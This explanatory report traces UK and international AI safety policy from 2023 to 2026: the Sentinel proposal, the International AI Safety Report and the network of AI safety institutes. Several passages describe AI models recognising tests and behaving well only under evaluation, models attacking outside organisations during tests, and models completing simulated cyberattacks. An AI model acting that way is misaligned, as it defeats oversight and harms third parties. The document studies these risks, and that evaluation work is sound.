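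The Sentinel proposal may have encouraged ministers to make the taskforce permanent, but it came too late to have done much more to shape the institute, despite the resemblance between the two. By 13 June, when the proposal came out, Sunak had already funded the taskforce and discussed safety with the three companies, and Blair and Hague praised him for starting the conversation about international rules. They urged that the taskforce's head report directly to the prime minister, but the government had promised something close to that in April. Sunak had announced the companies' offer of access to their models on 12 June, the day before the proposal was published.

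Blair and Hague's proposal shows how British research centres spread their ideas. Two of them, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had complained that a government review of computing power neglected who should be allowed to use it. Blair and Hague repeated the complaint. They also argued that firms renting out very large amounts of computing power should check their customers, as banks do, an idea they took from those two centres, OpenAI and a third centre at Cambridge. They wanted AI developers to report their largest training runs too. The British institute received no power to demand such reports, although Biden's order required something similar that October.

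Blair and Hague thanked 18 outsiders, including one researcher from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, three DeepMind employees and three people from the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose research the government later cited on existing harms to society. This group was broader than critics of the summit might expect, but the recommendations on who should advise the government favoured companies. Blair and Hague wanted the government to dissolve its AI Council and give priority to "meaningful input from leading global tech companies", because few people elsewhere understood the newest models. Their proposed laboratory was meant to end this dependence by giving the state its own experts.

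### Larry Ellison's money

The Tony Blair Institute could produce such reports quickly because it was rich. Geoghegan and Bulman (2025) report in *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* that the foundation of Larry Ellison, founder of the software company Oracle, had given or pledged at least £257 million since 2021. Lighthouse Reports (2025), one of the newsrooms behind the investigation, traced the money through the institute's accounts and American filings. Agência Pública, which led the coalition that supported the work, attributes $130 million of this to 2021–2023 and $218 million to later pledges. Ellison was already a major donor when the institute proposed Sentinel. The institute turned over $145.3 million in 2023 and grew to more than 900 staff.

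The reporters interviewed 29 current and former employees, most of them anonymously. One former senior adviser said that on technology policy "Oracle and TBI are inseparable". Others described joint retreats with Oracle and said they felt they were selling technology to governments that had more urgent problems. Two recalled that sections on risks had started to disappear from their draft reports.

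The institute replied that it and Oracle were separate entities and that it did not promote the commercial interests of Oracle or any other supplier. It said it worked with technology companies because it believed in the technology, and that its client governments alone chose what to buy. Its chief policy strategist, Benedict Macon-Cooney, said there was no conflict of interest and that donations were ringfenced. Geoghegan and Bulman do not suggest that anyone broke the law. Neither Oracle nor Ellison's foundation answered their questions.

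Their best evidence concerns health records. In February 2025 Ellison told a conference in Dubai, with Blair on the stage, that the data of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) were too "fragmented". Two weeks later a report from Blair's institute used the same word for the country's data. The shared word proves little, because the institute had already recommended a single point of access to NHS data in May 2024. Stronger evidence came after Labour won the election that July. The institute's health policy director joined a government working group, and the government's ten-year plan for the NHS included the single point of access.

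The institute also paid Tom Westgarth's salary while he worked on the government's AI plan in the science department. *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips et al., 2023) lists him as one of the Sentinel report's four authors. Critics in Washington had worried about the same arrangement with the Horizon fellows, but in the British case the think tank's largest known donor owned a stake in a company that sells to the British government.

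Sentinel is a poor example of Ellison's influence. A state laboratory that inspected AI models would have done little for Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing. The same report's proposals on computing power and public data suited Oracle better, but any AI enthusiast would have made them. The report also warned that AI systems able to act on their own might be too dangerous to develop to a high level, which does not sound like the boosterism that former staff complained about.

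### Present harms and future ones

AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* called the British emphasis on frontier risks disappointing. The group, which campaigns on harm from automated systems, argued that organisations worried about catastrophe already had plenty of money, connections and press attention, while biased or intrusive systems were hurting people. Donelan had defended the choice on a podcast, saying nobody else had done in-depth work "solely on the Frontier".

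The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Donelan meant that governments had neglected the most advanced models, and the state of her own department in June supports that claim. AlgorithmWatch was looking at charities and research groups, where this work was comparatively well funded. AlgorithmWatch says in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects a sole focus on artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at any intellectual task.

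The safety work probably didn't take much money from people dealing with present harms. The £100 million had been for adopting AI, so the taskforce's new emphasis would mostly have come at the expense of pilot projects and procurement. The institute also planned to test for discrimination, privacy and psychological harm, but mainly in the most advanced models. Someone who lost a benefit payment because of a crude scoring program would have to look to the existing regulators, among whom the government had divided responsibility for AI that March.

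The summit probably did draw some attention away from the critics' concerns. Ministers and heads of government had two days at Bletchley, and the British had chosen the agenda. Whether the British chose badly depends on how likely the extreme risks were, which nobody could measure in 2023. Some of those risks have looked less speculative since OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their models had attacked outside organisations during tests, though this does not help people whom biased systems had already harmed.

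Critics are right that the people involved came from a narrow circle, but this is a weaker explanation of the policy, because the taskforce had made safety a priority by 18 June and did not announce its advisory board until September. Christiano and Krueger could influence which risks the taskforce tested for, but ministers had already set its direction before the two joined. The question of influence is more relevant to the people who had access to the government in April and May. By then, Clifford was advising Sunak, and Rajkumar, whom Hogarth later credited with having "materially influenced" much of what Britain did on AI safety, had arrived in the department. The heads of three companies had also spent part of a day with the prime minister.

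### Why safety, and why Britain

Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", referring to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. As Haas would expect, the shock led officials to consult specialists. ChatGPT's release explains why the government was interested in AI in 2023, but it cannot explain the institute on its own. Ministers had known about ChatGPT for months when they announced a taskforce focused mainly on AI adoption, and other rich countries had experienced the same shock.

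The companies had reasons to like the idea, since government testers could lend credibility to their products without being able to hold up a release, and talk of extreme risks made those products sound powerful. The May statement, which came out of a meeting with the companies, was the first government announcement to mention existential threats. It doesn't record who raised the subject, and Sunak may already have had it in mind. In 2025 he asked the official committee on former ministers' jobs about becoming a paid adviser to Anthropic (ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025)). A job two years later is weak evidence about his motives in 2023, but it is a good reason to want the full record of that meeting.

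Sunak's wish for a British role best explains the form the policy took. In April his government wanted to make the country a "science and technology superpower by 2030", and by November it still wanted Britain to lead, but as a "global hub" for AI safety. Apart from DeepMind, which had its headquarters in London, Britain had very little that could compete with American companies, but hardly any government had yet claimed a leading role in safety. Once Sunak had called an international summit on the subject, he needed something to show his guests, and the obvious choice was to make permanent a taskforce that had already been working for a few months.

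## 2023–2026: the International AI Safety Report

Besides testing models, the AI Safety Institute took on the staff work for a scientific assessment that governments had agreed at Bletchley to support. Yoshua Bengio leads the assessment, which began as the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI and is now called the International AI Safety Report. The UK government said that the report's rules drew on the practice of bodies such as the IPCC. Governments nominate experts who comment on the drafts, but the report does not need government approval, which is the most contentious step in the climate panel's process.

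### One drafting cycle

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules that let the chair decide the report's scope, who writes it and how the final version reads. The government wrote these rules for the first report, and the second seems to have been produced in much the same way.

That second cycle began with a planning phase from February to July 2025, for which Bengio had two advisers. The writing team had more than 30 members, including two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The team then combined the chapters and sent the whole text to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members countries and intergovernmental organisations had nominated. It also went to 24 senior advisers, among them the economist Daron Acemoglu, and to 18 companies and about 30 civil society groups. (One of these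 groups, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's software industry.)

Under the 2024 rules, the panel meets at least twice for each report, with Bengio as chair. The secretariat collects comments and works with him to find wording that every member accepts. If they can't find any, Bengio decides. Members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. An IPCC delegate who still disagreed could hold up the summary until the wording changed.

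The International AI Safety Report takes much less time to produce than an IPCC assessment. The report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) came out on 3 February 2026 and drew on research published before December 2025. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which followed a workshop of experts on AI and international relations, puts a full IPCC cycle at five to seven years.

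The drawback is that governments can more easily disown the findings. The 2026 report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, or even those of the chair. Governments still benefit from taking part. Panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a list of members from July 2025. Canada's member was its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, who was well placed to do so.

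### From Seoul to Delhi

The interim edition came out on 17 May 2024, ahead of a summit in Seoul (techUK's *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*). *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues) reports that it had 75 contributors. The full version was due by the end of 2024 but appeared on 29 January 2025, shortly before the next summit, in Paris.

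In October 2025 the team published a short update, explaining that AI was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Another update followed before the second full report, which had more than 100 contributors and ran to 220 pages. The report came out two weeks before a summit in Delhi.

Officials with little time may have read only the press release, which made a stronger claim than the report on at least one point. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), the press release, mentions tasks of "multiple hours". Both can be true, because an agent may sometimes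 finish a long task that it usually fails. But the press release leaves out "reliably", which matters to anyone deciding how much to trust these systems.

### No recommendations, and fewer subjects

The report makes no policy recommendations. Pouget and colleagues give the usual reason for leaving out recommendations, that experts who make them risk their scientific credibility and get drawn into international politics. Leaving them out probably also made it easier to assemble a panel with nominees from China, the EU and Saudi Arabia, who would have struggled to agree on what to recommend.

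Bengio and colleagues write that developers can make AI systems more robust by layering several safeguards, so that an attack that gets past one may fail against the next. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* mistakenly presents this as a recommendation. The mistake is understandable, since telling worried officials that a measure works comes close to advising them to use it. Bengio and colleagues do not say whether the law should require layered safeguards.

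Bengio is open about his own policy views. When the 2026 edition came out, he told Transformer that an international agreement was in countries' "rational interest", but he said this as an AI researcher and not as the report's chair. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider had made a similar distinction in 1988. The practice is honest, but readers who see only a headline with Bengio's name will not know in which role he was speaking.

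The subject matter has narrowed too. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, while the 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do. In his foreword, Bengio explains that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including a new UN scientific panel, will cover the other topics.

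The report's scope is somewhat arbitrary. The 2026 edition covers scams that use AI-generated content and "AI companion" apps with tens of millions of users, although neither is confined to the most advanced systems. It excludes bias in ordinary AI systems, which is also a present harm.

Pouget and colleagues had complained in 2024 that even the interim report was too narrow. It left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which were already affecting many people, and it covered only risks when many countries cared at least as much about benefits. But they also thought that no single body could be fast, comprehensive and acceptable to every government. They therefore proposed a broad assessment that UN member states would help to write and a yearly one in which independent scientists would examine only the risks of advanced AI. The narrower 2026 edition fits the second of these.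 Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, had by then joined Bengio's writing group.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say they want to help governments with an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to a serious danger. The Bellagio group made the same argument against waiting in 1987, about the climate. The risk of acting too soon deserves more attention with AI than with the climate, because the technology can change before a law takes effect.

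The report's evidence on loss of control changed between editions. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, quote the 2025 edition's warning that loss-of-control scenarios could lead to the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity". They attribute this view to some experts and add that experts disagree about how likely or how close the scenarios are. The 2025 edition also listed capabilities associated with loss of control, including scheming and "situational awareness", roughly a model's knowledge of its own circumstances.

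The 2026 summary defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. According to the summary, current systems are still not capable enough to pose this risk, but it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. This is a form of situational awareness, one of the capabilities on the 2025 list. Such a model might behave well only when someone is testing it, so its developers could release it without noticing a dangerous ability.

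The report found that reliable testing had become harder, so an official who might have decided to wait for better tests would not necessarily have got clearer evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several attacks. These need not count as loss of control by the report's definition, since the companies could still have had a way to stop the models. They were real incidents of the kind some people had been waiting for as evidence, but that evidence came only after outsiders had been attacked.

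The dilemma describes the official's problem but does not solve it. Deciding how much evidence is enough requires a value judgement about which mistake would be worse, and the report avoids judgements of that kind.

### How experts disagree in print

The 2024 rules require the writers to say where experts agree and to explain where and why they disagree. For example, the 2026 edition reports that some economists expect new work to make up for what AI replaces, while others think widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. For the years to 2030, the writers used four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to faster progress, instead of choosing one forecast.

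The interim report records a formal objection from Ireland's panel member, who was concerned that its tone was "excessively negative". The right to have an objection recorded is modest, but it lets readers see who objected and to what. An IPCC summary doesn't record the losing side of an argument. Bengio's report can also leave out an objection if a panel member raises it in a meeting and then gives in.

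### One chair with many posts

Pouget and colleagues also list the chair's full editorial control among the report's limitations. That control matters more because Bengio, the chair, advises so many other bodies. He sat on the advisory board of Britain's AI taskforce and helped to draft the EU's code of practice. He is now a member of the EU's scientific panel and the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, and co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI. He is also scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety. Officials in London, Brussels and New York could each believe they had consulted a separate group of experts, even though Bengio had helped to shape each group's advice.

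The UN panel may already have taken up the evidence dilemma from the International AI Safety Report. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's preliminary report of July 2026 describes an "evidence challenge", in which governments need evidence to govern AI but may be too late to act by the time it is clear. The two ideas are very similar, and Bengio is an obvious link, though people who study risk have made the same point for decades. The UN panel's press release, as Xinhua quotes it, mentions the danger of waiting but not the drawbacks of acting too early.

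There are decent replies to the criticism. A report with one person in charge can come out on time, and readers know who is responsible if it is wrong. The more than 100 contributors also have their own reputations to protect. Bengio and colleagues write that the whole writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content, which is more collective than the 2024 rules describe. The report also includes the judgement that current systems cannot yet escape human control, which a chair who mainly wanted to alarm people would be unlikely to publish.

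These replies answer the charge that Bengio could slant the text on his own. They are less useful against the worry that he chose the writers, since he would not need to overrule writers who already agreed with him.

### One sponsor

Britain commissioned the report, owns the copyright and supplies most of the secretariat, which recruits the writers and collects the panel's comments. Of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition, nine work for Britain's AI Security Institute and five for Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio, the report's chair, used to direct and still advises.

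The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that neither governments nor industry influenced its content. It also says that the chair and the panel agreed on the procedures, whereas Pouget and colleagues say that Britain alone set them. The government announced the procedures and published the panel's membership on the same day in February 2024, so the panel probably accepted what Britain had drafted.

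Britain has no obvious interest in exaggerating or hiding a particular risk, as an oil producer might in a climate report, but it does have some stake, because its institute matters more if advanced AI is dangerous. A more practical worry is that a future government could lose interest and stop paying, as the sponsors of the 1980s climate advisory group in effect did.

Britain has promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term host. Pouget and colleagues considered three candidates. The network of national AI safety institutes was the natural successor, but its future was uncertain. The OECD had experience of similar work, but its membership is exclusive. The International Science Council was less politically contentious but had weaker funding. Britain still provided the secretariat when the second full report came out.

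### The United States stays away

The 2026 edition lists panel nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States, which took part in the first report, is not on the list. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to put their country's name to the final one.

The American government has not publicly explained why. It may have disliked the content, but a general retreat from international bodies seems more likely, since it had announced its withdrawal from the IPCC and many other such bodies the month before. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Delhi summit on 20 February that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. He also criticised policies that focus on safety and "speculative risks", according to Boursorama's *Intelligence artificielle : les États-Unis ne veulent pas entendre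 parler d'une gouvernance mondiale* (2026). He would probably have disliked a report on emerging risks, even one without recommendations.

The United States' refusal had little effect on the text. No government has a veto, so the United States could not have delayed publication. Many of the writers and advisers worked at American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the draft. But the report lost a channel into the government with the most power over those companies.

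### Citations and effects

The organisers describe the report in *International AI Safety Report* (2025) as "the authoritative reference" for governments and say it is "already shaping debates". But much of the available evidence shows only that people received or cited it.

DSIT, the British science department and the report's sponsor, wrote about the 2025 edition to Chi Onwurah, who chairs a House of Commons select committee. The Australian Government's web page *International AI safety report 2026* summarises the second edition and names Australia's panel member, Liming Zhu. Panel members had agreed to do this kind of promotion, and it may have brought the findings to officials who would otherwise have missed them.

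Scholefield and colleagues make more use of the 2025 edition. They propose a treaty requiring strict oversight of any AI model training that uses more than a set amount of computing power. The first sentence of their abstract quotes the warning about extinction and attributes it to "leading experts", without mentioning the disagreement, which comes up only later in the paper. The report gave their case some authority, but the idea of such a treaty did not come from it, since several of the proposals they review date from 2023, before any edition existed.

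The report seems more likely to have influenced the EU's code of practice. The 2026 edition has a section on each of the four risks that the code always requires providers to assess, but the code came out seven months before that edition. Even a close match with the 2025 edition could not show whether the other drafters had learned from the report or from Bengio, who worked on both the report and the code.

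Summits are a harder test of the report's influence, because the organisers timed each full edition for one. The first was for the Paris summit in February 2025, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." In 2023 his predecessor, Kamala Harris, had spoken of "the full spectrum of AI risk". The evidence had grown between the two speeches, but the American government had also changed, and that evidently mattered more. India, which hosted the next summit, was friendlier to the report. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one of the forewords to the 2026 edition, asking for fair access to computing power and data as well as for safety.

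### A conference instead

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, contrasts the Harris and Vance speeches to argue that summits are too political for scientists to reach agreement there. He distinguishes three tasks: generating evidence, synthesising it, and working out what scientists agree on. He thinks nobody organises the third for AI policy, and he wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to do it.

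He calls Bengio's report the best synthesis available and wants it to remain a synthesis. It can describe agreement that already exists, but producing it takes more than a hundred people many months, so he doesn't think they could build new agreement as well. An official reading a synthesis might learn that three studies found a certain safeguard effective and two did not, but she would need a consensus statement to learn whether most specialists, having argued about those five studies, think the safeguard works.

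NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in 2024 and is highly regarded, so Bommasani expects both scientists and governments to take its conclusions seriously. He would borrow several practices from the IPCC, including an open call for nominations, repeated meetings to discuss disagreements, and standard terms for degrees of likelihood. Participants would not vote, and the text would include any unresolved disagreements. He does not expect AI researchers to agree on everything, but thinks clear agreement on even a few specific topics would help governments choose technically feasible measures.

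The plan would remove dependence on one government but increase dependence on industry. Bommasani acknowledges that AI companies send many of NeurIPS's participants, hold positions in its leadership and provide much of its money. He thinks the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. That seems optimistic, because the conference can replace a reviewer who has a conflict, but it has no other source of researchers and funds for the whole field.

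It would also remain tied to the existing network. Bommasani belongs to the writing group of the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio sits on the NeurIPS advisory board.

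## 2024–2026: the network of AI safety institutes

The International AI Safety Report reviews published research, while AI safety institutes produce their own evidence by testing models, often before release. Britain and the United States announced institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to give their governments the technical ability to evaluate cutting-edge models, and other countries followed, as Time reported a year later. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

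Companies voluntarily let these institutes test unreleased models. In the autumn of 2026, the British institute temporarily lost access to some American models because the White House had asked the companies to hold them back.

### Who joined

In May 2024, at the summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to work together on the science of AI safety. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier, is not listed. The UK government said the signatories would align their work on research, standards and testing.

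The network that met in San Francisco in November 2024 differed slightly from the group that had signed in Seoul. Germany and Italy were missing, and Kenya had joined. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US cabinet members Gina Raimondo and Antony Blinken had confirmed Kenya's place in September. Raimondo had also launched the network in Seoul, so the United States probably had a large say in who belonged.

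The ten members call themselves "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety" in their mission statement of 21 November, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Jackson's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (2024) reports that the San Francisco meeting also brought more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content. This was far less than the £100 million with which Britain had started its taskforce.

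The members have very different powers. The AI Act lets the European Commission inspect models, while American agencies need the developers' consent. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute cannot compel a company to share anything.

The members with the strongest legal powers do not necessarily know the most about the models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls the British institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, and companies have routinely let it test models before release. The Commission has legal powers but had learned of some incidents from the press.

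### Why joint tests are hard

In San Francisco, the network announced the results of its first joint testing exercise. Joint testing is difficult because two institutes can test the same model carefully and still get different results.

Suppose testers in London put 100 dangerous requests to a model in English, and testers in Nairobi put the same requests to it in Swahili. The model refuses 95 in London and 80 in Nairobi. It may be less likely to refuse in Swahili, but the translator may also have made some requests sound harmless, or the two teams may have disagreed about whether a vague, partial answer counts as a refusal. To find out, the teams would need bilingual speakers to check the translations, and each team would have to grade a sample of the answers the other collected.

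Testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, involves even more choices. The testers decide which tools the agent gets, how long it may work and how much to spend on computing. An institute that stops a test after two hours may miss an ability that another institute finds after ten hours.

Shared software removes some of these differences. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, a free testing program that the British institute wrote. This may be Britain's most lasting influence on the others, since an institute that builds its tests in Inspect has a practical reason to keep using it whatever its government thinks of AI safety.

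Before the San Francisco meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo) suggested that members also seek agreement on some of the practices companies should follow. It particularly recommended work on safety frameworks, in which a company sets out how it will manage serious risks. The network has concentrated on measurement instead. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces a document on good evaluation practice that the network published after a later meeting in Seoul. Governments can agree more easily on how to test a model than on what its developer must do if the model fails, and those that want no new rules can still accept an agreement on testing.

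### The word "safety" disappears

The summits were the first to drop "safety" from their names. Britain had held an AI Safety Summit, but France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. JD Vance's speech in Paris made the turn away from safety explicit, but the turn was not entirely American, since the hosts chose these names themselves.

During 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December, after talks in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new focus reflects the members' long-term priorities and the pace of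 AI development. A title about measurement was probably also more acceptable to the Trump administration.

The network's stated purpose changed along with its name. In 2024 its members wanted to "advance AI safety". The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, written before the Delhi summit, says shared ways of understanding AI are needed "to build trust and support confident adoption". British ministers had given much the same reason for their taskforce in April 2023, before they turned to safety. The Biden administration had also used the language of business when it announced the network, promising a scientific basis for "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI innovation" in a NIST fact sheet on the San Francisco launch.

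The British institute's work seems to have changed less than its new name suggests. As the AI Security Institute, it has published a study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people, a question more about society than security. Its best-known results in 2026 were about cyberattacks, but its founding paper had already listed misuse, harm to society and loss of control. At the end of November its directors warned the prime minister about losing control of AI, which an institute that dealt only with ordinary security would have had little reason to do.

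The American centre is harder to judge. The White House was reportedly curbing its work in June 2026, but by September wanted American agencies to examine new models before the British did, so it evidently thought government testing was important.

### The Zero Energy test

In April 2026 the British institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. Because the model failed in the other seven, the institute could still use the test to measure whether later models did better.

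On 1 December it published the results of a harder test, Zero Energy, which had taken five months to design, build and secure. The test simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. The models had to gain control of the research systems, and nobody had planted a route for them to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the American company SpecterOps helped to build the test and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its defences.

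Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, evidently from one of its faster runs.

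A time limit can greatly affect a result. Given the median times, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least half the time if the testers had stopped every run after 24 hours, and an institute with a smaller budget might have concluded that the model was unreliable.

The two tests used different networks and models from different companies, so the change from 3 successes in 10 to success in every run doesn't establish a trend. Comparing the three OpenAI models is sounder because they all faced the same network. But once a model always passes a test, only speed and cost can show how much better the next one is. The institute had spent five months on a test that two models solved the first time it used them.

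Its technical report includes many caveats, mostly about conditions that made the models' task easier. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the usual Windows protections, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The simulated company also had no cloud services or real users, which made it unlike most real companies. But the institute thought that better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the results, and it called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The results could understate what the models can do and still overstate how well they would do against a real company.

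### What officials did with the warnings

The National Cyber Security Centre responded the same day. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, called the result a significant step up and told British organisations to review their risk assessments. He added that it did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The test fairly clearly led to official advice, although the centre had helped with it and was already willing to read the report.

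The institute's influence on the prime minister, Andy Burnham, is less clear. On Sunday 29 November 2026, its directors warned him in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that, without a change of direction, AI could improve faster than people's "ability to oversee and control" it (quoted from The Guardian in ASPI's *Anthropic cracks quantum-safe maths — in theory*, 2026). Burnham's office published the letter the next day, when he also said that the world had reached a "tipping point" on AI and called for "global guardrails".

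The letter gave him expert support, but he had already decided on much of this policy. In September he had told the UN General Assembly that he wanted a single set of global principles and standards for the most advanced AI. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported in October that AI would be the main subject of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. He published his own officials' warning within a day, so he had probably been expecting it. Haas's observation that some officials ask for advice to support a policy they have already chosen may apply here.

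Burnham had a more pressing reason to speak that week, because a cyberattack had just locked people out of the online systems for universal credit and pensions. He told MPs that AI had enabled the attack and that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He ordered an investigation and a review of departments' defences. Voters who could not see their benefit payments would have demanded this even without a letter, though the institute's tests may have helped officials believe that AI could carry out such an attack.

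The Zero Energy result came out a day after Burnham's remarks, so its publication cannot have caused them. But the institute could have told him about the result privately, and its letter makes this more likely.

### Models kept in America

On 24 September 2026, the same week Burnham was promoting the institute at the United Nations, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* names the Office of the National Cyber Director as the source of the request. An official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The aim is reasonable, because a model that finds software weaknesses is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them.

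Anthropic did not give the institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request. LBC says the reversal followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted it as a sign of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety.

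Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption must have lasted longer for at least one model, because de Zoete had written to Parliament about Mythos 5.1 earlier in September. The American official also said that the policy had been to review every new frontier model first. If so, the British may have depended on American permission for some time before the newspapers reported it.

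A British law requiring companies to share their models would not fully solve this problem, because a company whose own government had told it to hold a model back might delay selling it in Britain. Testers don't need permission to study models with published weights, which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese models of this kind, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Without early access, British testers could still have studied models close to the frontier, but they would have learned about the newest dangers months late.

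Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help British testing companies become trusted suppliers, and that it do more research on verification, meaning ways to check what AI developers and their systems are really doing. Helping those companies would also give the institute an interest in the testing industry's growth, which might conflict with its job of telling ministers how dangerous AI is.

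### Evaluators inside the companies

After the summer's attacks on outside organisations, the companies offered another form of scrutiny. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access".

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing finished models is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company developing it, long before release, and the danger also depends on the company's own procedures, such as how well it monitors its models. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote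 this, but the argument is sound, and it applies to government institutes that see a model only shortly before its release.

Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses use AI and also owns one of the consultancies behind the EU's code of practice. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It admits that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them.

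On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR. METR is a non-profit that worked with Britain's taskforce in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

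Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the second level see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require them to remove certain information. METR, at the third level, has similar publication rights and can also object publicly to a redaction, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

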